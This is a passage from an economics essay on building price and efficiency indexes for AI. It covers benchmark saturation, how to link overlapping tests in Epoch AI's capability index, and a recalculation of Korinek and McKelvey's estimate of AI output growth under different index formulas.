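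AI data are much worse than this. Training compute is a joint cost, so users never see a separate cost for each skill. Inference has prices, but users' preferences have changed along with them. In the invented three-skill example, the compute needed for agentic work fell by a factor of 6.25 relative to text prediction, and its relative use grew 225-fold. If preferences were stable, σ would be ln 225 / ln 6.25, or about 3.0. The same calculation gives 2.6 for reasoning relative to text prediction and 4.0 for agentic work relative to reasoning, so no single σ fits all three skills. If part of the shift came from a change in preferences, all of these estimates are also unreliable. Until somebody measures how users respond to price cuts on unchanged models, an index should report the effect of adding a skill as a range, separately from the gains on existing skills.

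### When every new model passes the test

A test is *saturated* when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Tests tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, was saturated in about half a year. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the later scores.

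| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A chained index with links every January would miss this rise completely, because the test did not exist in January 2026 and scores on it will have no room left to improve by January 2027.

The software around a model can also affect whether it passes the threshold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two setups. In the standard one, which treats all companies' models alike, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. In the other, it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it scored 99.9%. The whole run cost about $26,000 in the first setup and $19,000 in the second. With a threshold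 of 90%, the skill therefore had a finite price only in the second setup. The earlier scores in the table probably come from the standard setup, so part of the jump in September reflects the change of setup. An index builder should choose one setup for each skill and treat a switch as a new test.

Training on similar puzzles can also saturate a test early. While solving one of the older grid puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by their ARC-AGI numbers, although the testers had not mentioned the test or its numbering. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data. Some of the measured gain may therefore be specific to the test.

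The compute needed to reach a skill's old threshold can keep falling after the test is saturated, because developers may keep finding ways to reach it with smaller models. This is the catch-up progress that MIRI measured. But if developers stop training small models for that skill, or testers stop running the test, the recorded compute stays the same and the index shows no progress.

Suppose text prediction and mathematics each take up half of all spending. In year 1 the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 for text and 10 for mathematics, so the Törnqvist multiplier is √20, or 4.47. The mathematics test is then saturated, and nobody updates its recorded compute requirement of 1 unit. Reaching a harder mathematics threshold takes 100 units of compute at the start of year 2 and 10 at the end. The compute needed for text halves again. The index builder can handle year 2 in several ways.

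| Treatment of mathematics | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 1.41 | 6.3 |
| Drop mathematics | 2.00 | 8.9 |
| Switch to the harder threshold, with its cost measured at both dates | 4.47 | 20 |
| Switch, but compare its new cost with the old threshold's cost | 0.45 | 2.0 |

Keeping the old threshold treats mathematics as if it had stopped improving. Dropping mathematics amounts to assuming it improved as fast as the remaining skills, here by a factor of 2. That is a poor guess for a skill that had improved tenfold the year before. The last row is wrong because it counts the greater difficulty of the new threshold as a loss of efficiency.

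Switching correctly requires an *overlap*, a date at which somebody has measured the unit costs for both thresholds. The multipliers come from the old threshold up to that date and from the harder one afterwards. If the harder threshold is still out of reach at the overlap, its multiplier will be infinite, so introducing it while the old one still has room for improvement is safest. The switch also assumes that progress on hard problems represents progress on the whole skill, which is less convincing if most users still ask easy questions.

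A solved skill should leave the basket only when people stop using it. Users may keep using a large share of their compute for translation long after it is solved, and any further fall in the compute it needs still benefits them. If a solved skill does leave, its share should not enter λ_old in Feenstra's formula as if the skill had disappeared, because the formula would then show a loss even though users can still do everything they could before.

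### Linking overlapping tests

Few models have taken every test, so an index builder often has to link tests through the models that took more than one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Overview*, does this on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

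Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 90% on the old test and 10% on the new. A score of 90% puts the model ln(9)/0.1, or about 22 points, above the old test's difficulty, and 10% puts it 22 points below the new test's. The new test is therefore 44 points harder. Now suppose a second model has taken only the old test, a third has taken only the new one, and each scores 50%. We can then place the third model 44 points above the second.

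Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, much as the pooled regression for detecting chain drift estimates all dates and products together. It doesn't have to set a date for retiring a test. At a score of 99%, one more point of capability changes the expected score about 1/25 as much as at 50%, so a saturated test has little effect on the estimates for new models but still helps rank old ones. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. If developers solved most tests at once and the replacements were still far too hard, a new model might not qualify.

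The equation depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes two temperatures. These two scores have no uncertainty, and every other score is relative to them. New data about either anchor can therefore change every other model's score. If new results widened the underlying gap between the two anchors by 10%, a model at 170 would fall to about 168 even if its underlying distance above GPT-5 had not changed.

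Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds benchmarks, so old scores may shift slightly. It says it may also revisit the anchors. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate because almost every model scores near zero on it. Epoch AI thinks its method probably overestimates that difficulty until more models do well.

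Linking tests gives capability scores, which an index builder still has to convert into compute multipliers. Epoch AI did this by estimating how much capability rises with training compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same. The annual multiplier was about 5 using the estimate from the original Llama, 4 using Llama 2 and 20 using Llama 3.1, an uncertainty that better links between tests would not remove.

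The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. If the only models tested on both mathematics and programming are unusually good at programming, the programming test will look easier than it is. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the separate scores for mathematics and software engineering are designed to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Comparing them can reveal that a model is better at one skill than the other, but not which skill has improved faster. Measuring that would require linking mathematics tests only with other mathematics tests, doing the same for programming, and estimating the effect of compute on each scale separately.

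## A published index of AI output recomputed under each formula

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Their output index depends on efficiency because they estimate how much was spent on AI and then calculate how much more each dollar bought. They publish enough detail to recalculate the total with other formulas.

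### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of how much electricity data centres use. For a given mix of chips, computing output rises in proportion to power use, so they can use data on each chip's power draw and share of the installed stock to convert electricity into working hours for each type of chip. They then multiply these hours by rental prices to get spending.

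| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Compute (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.9 | 1.09 |
| 2024 | 90.5 | 3.41 |
| 2025 | 219.2 | 10.7 |

Compute is measured in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Compute grew faster than spending, at about 3.1-fold a year compared with about 2.4-fold, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

These spending figures are not fully nominal, because Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant over time. If rents fell, actual spending grew more slowly than the table shows. As a cross-check, they also estimated spending growth from global chip sales, which gave 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for their different geographic coverage.

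Almost no data exist on how developers divide compute between inference and training. Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split in every year, based on anecdotal accounts. "Training" here includes experiments and other research as well as the final training runs.

### Adjusting for quality

The inference prices come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which groups the models on OpenRouter into tiers by their average score on eight benchmarks. For each tier, it records the lowest price of a million prompt tokens, the tokens a customer sends to the model.

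Korinek and McKelvey combine the tiers in a Fisher price index with monthly links, which are short enough that temporary discounts can cause some drift. Each link includes only tiers that already existed in the previous month, so an expensive new tier doesn't look like a price rise. However, the new tier's arrival never counts as a gain, as with any skill admitted one period late.

The index falls by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens at the same level of performance. But newer models write longer answers, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Epoch AI's data. Korinek and McKelvey put this growth at 2.2 times a year, which reduces the annual gain to about 16 times (35/2.2).

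For training, they use the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. They round the yearly efficiency gain to a factor of 3, but their published growth rates imply 2.83, which means the compute needed halves every eight months.

The output growth for 2024 is then

inference: 2.45 × 35/2.2 = 39.0

training: 3.12 × 2.83 = 8.8

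where 2.45 is the growth in spending and 3.12 the growth in compute. The factors for 2025 are 38.5 and 8.9. The two years look alike partly because Korinek and McKelvey use the same quality adjustments in both. Their index therefore can't show whether AI progress sped up or slowed down between 2024 and 2025.

### The total under each formula

To combine inference and training, Korinek and McKelvey average the two growth rates, weighted by shares of spending. This is a *Laspeyres quantity index*, which values the output of both years at the old prices:

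Q_L = Σ [s_i(old) × q_i]

Here q_i is the factor by which the output of activity i grew, and s_i(old) is its old share of spending. With equal shares, the result for 2024 is (38.98 + 8.82)/2 = 23.9, which matches the published growth of 2,290%. A *Paasche quantity index* values both years at the new prices:

Q_P = 1 / Σ [s_i(new) / q_i]

For 2024 this gives 14.4, and the Fisher index gives 18.5. The paper doesn't report these alternatives. They and the other recalculations below are simple arithmetic from its tables.

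| Formula | 2024 | 2025 | Chained, both years | Direct, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 23.9 | 23.7 | 567 | 790 |
| Fisher | 18.5 | 18.5 | 343 | 343 |
| Paasche | 14.4 | 14.4 | 208 | 149 |

Under the Fisher formula, output grew by about 1,750% a year, less than the "over 2000%" in the paper's abstract. The highest two-year total is more than five times the lowest, although all the totals use the same data.

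The direct Laspeyres index exceeds the chained one because it keeps 2023 prices. At those prices, inference makes up 82% of the value of output by 2024, so its rapid growth in 2025 gets that weight, while the chained index resets the weight to 50%.

Laspeyres gives the highest figure here, although it gave the lowest for efficiency in the earlier examples. The order reverses because growth in spending equals growth in prices times growth in quantities. If we value quantities at old prices, we have to measure the price change with the new basket for the two to multiply to the growth in spending. A Laspeyres quantity index therefore pairs with a Paasche efficiency multiplier, and vice versa.

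| Formula | Growth in output, 2024 | Gain in output per dollar, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 23.9 | 5.9 |
| Fisher | 18.5 | 7.6 |
| Paasche | 14.4 | 9.8 |

Multiplying the 9.8 in the last row by the 2.45-fold growth in spending gives about 23.9, the Laspeyres figure for output. Likewise, 5.9 × 2.45 is about 14.4. Only the Fisher formula gives a matching pair, 7.6 and 18.5, in the same row.

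### Why chaining makes no difference to Fisher here

The Fisher index gives 343 whether or not we chain it, which looks like a point in its favour. But the agreement comes from the assumed even split. If the two activities grow by factors a and b and each has a share of one-half at both dates, then

Q_L × Q_P = (a + b)/2 × 2ab/(a + b) = ab

and the Fisher index is √(ab), the plain geometric mean. Geometric means with constant weights multiply neatly, so two yearly links give the same result as one direct comparison. The Törnqvist index is also √(ab) in this case.

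Constant spending shares alone do not make the chained and direct Fisher indexes equal. If inference took 80% of spending in all three years and both activities grew at the same rates as before, the chained Fisher index would be 758 and the direct one 628. The Törnqvist index would be 832 whether chained or direct, because it is a geometric mean whose weights stay fixed when shares are constant.

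The split also affects the growth rate. With those growth factors, the Fisher figure for 2024 would be 12.4 if inference had a 20% share and 27.6 if it had 80%. Better data on how companies divide their compute would therefore be at least as useful as a better formula.

### AI GDP and negative output

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that sells AI services to the human economy and imports electricity and labour. AI GDP is the value of the island's final output minus these imports. In current dollars, it grew from $41.9 billion in 2023 to $250.7 billion in 2025. In real terms, it grew about 27-fold each year.

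The published explanation is that AI GDP grew faster than AI output because imports grew slowly. However, the published figures use a chained Fisher index for AI GDP and a Laspeyres index for AI output. With Fisher for both, the gap is wider, 27 against 18.5. Some of this gap comes from a markup on inference for the services built on top of it, which raises inference's share of output from 50% to 60%.

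AI GDP has to be chained. If the price of AI services fell as fast as that of inference, the island's entire 2023 output would be worth only about $1.5 billion at 2025 prices, whereas its imports cost $4.2 billion in 2023. Unless electricity and labour became much cheaper, AI GDP for 2023 is negative at 2025 prices, and a direct Fisher index would require the square root of a negative number. Links of a year or less avoid this problem because 2023 output is still worth about $6.9 billion at 2024 prices.

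The chained index also gives an odd result for 2025, putting AI GDP at $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars. That is more than the whole American economy produced in 2023, and nobody would have bought nearly that much AI at 2023 prices.

### What the price index measures

The inference prices are too broad a measure for an index of algorithmic efficiency. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that output per unit of inference compute grew 12.5-fold a year (39.0/3.12). Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress lowered inference prices by a factor of only about 3 a year.

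The data cover different periods, which probably explains some of the gap. Demirer and colleagues' prices begin in July 2023 and include the steep early declines. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. Gundlach and colleagues start in April 2024 and consider the early years unrepresentative. The gap also arises because counting arithmetic operations misses improvements in chips' memory and connections, as Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge. Some of the 12.5 is therefore hardware progress.

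Changes in profit margins could also distort the measured gain, because Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from the cost of compute but measure quality with the prices customers pay. If margins fell from 60% to 40% of the price in a year, that alone would cut prices by a third and make a true gain of 10.6 look like 16. They cite evidence that margins are positive but modest, which they consider consistent with stable margins.

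Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, that the price of AI should reflect gains from every layer of its production, including hardware, because a deployed model depends on all of them. That is sensible for national accounts, which measure output, but the resulting index is a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency gains.

The price index also follows the cheapest model in each tier, which is often not the one people use. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores but had about a quarter of the traffic in December 2025. Customers paid roughly $1 per million prompt tokens throughout 2025 because they kept moving to better models as the older tiers became cheaper. The 35-fold gain is real for someone who keeps buying the same level of performance from the cheapest seller,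 but few customers do that.

The tiers are levels of a general score, not separate skills. Demirer and colleagues think the choice of benchmarks matters little, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes price declines as unequal across tasks. Programming accounts for almost half of OpenRouter's traffic but only two of the eight benchmarks. None of the benchmarks covers long projects in which a model works with software tools, so a price index for agentic work could look quite different.

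The basket on the training side is even narrower. Its factor of 3 comes from text prediction by models released up to 2023, but Korinek and McKelvey apply it to all research compute in 2024 and 2025, including the later stages of training that taught models to reason. Their chained index therefore contains a fixed basket with one skill, which had stopped being representative before the index's first link.

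### How much the growth rate could change

Korinek and McKelvey argue that their main conclusion would hold under reasonable changes to the assumptions. To check this, we can replace their quality adjustments with other estimates and recalculate the Fisher index for 2024. For inference, we can use the 5- to 10-fold yearly price falls from Gundlach and colleagues, which already account for longer answers. For training, Epoch AI's work on linking benchmarks gives yearly efficiency gains of about 6 times, and MIRI's study of catch-up progress gives 20 times as its author's personal estimate. The lowest plausible training figure is 1.5 times, the bottom of the updated range for text prediction.

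| Assumption changed | Growth in output, 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5 |
| Inference prices fall 10-fold | 14.7 |
| Inference prices fall 5-fold | 10.4 |
| Training methods improve 6-fold | 27.0 |
| Training methods improve 20-fold | 49.3 |
| Inference prices fall 5-fold, training methods improve 1.5-fold | 7.6 |

Even the lowest result is growth of 660% in a year, so the published claim that output measured this way is growing extraordinarily fast is right. The exact rate is much less certain. It depends more on the estimates of quality change than on the choice between Laspeyres and Paasche, which moves the 2024 figure only from 14.4 to 23.9.

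None of these figures measures how much users benefit. The blog Conversable Economist objects that extra speed and power may be worth little beyond some point, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% rise in value. Korinek and McKelvey largely agree, noting that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. But many consumers use AI for free, and their benefits do not appear in revenue. If all the measured quality gains had passed directly into final goods and services, American GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey treat these figures as an upper bound.

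Evidence on how customers respond to prices is only starting to appear. Using daily price differences between companies that sell the same model, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If that held for all inference, a 16-fold price fall would raise use somewhat more than 16-fold and spending only a little. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, however, use rose 39-fold. Much of the remaining growth probably came from new customers and new kinds of work. If so, the mix of skills people wanted was changing while the index was measuring their price.
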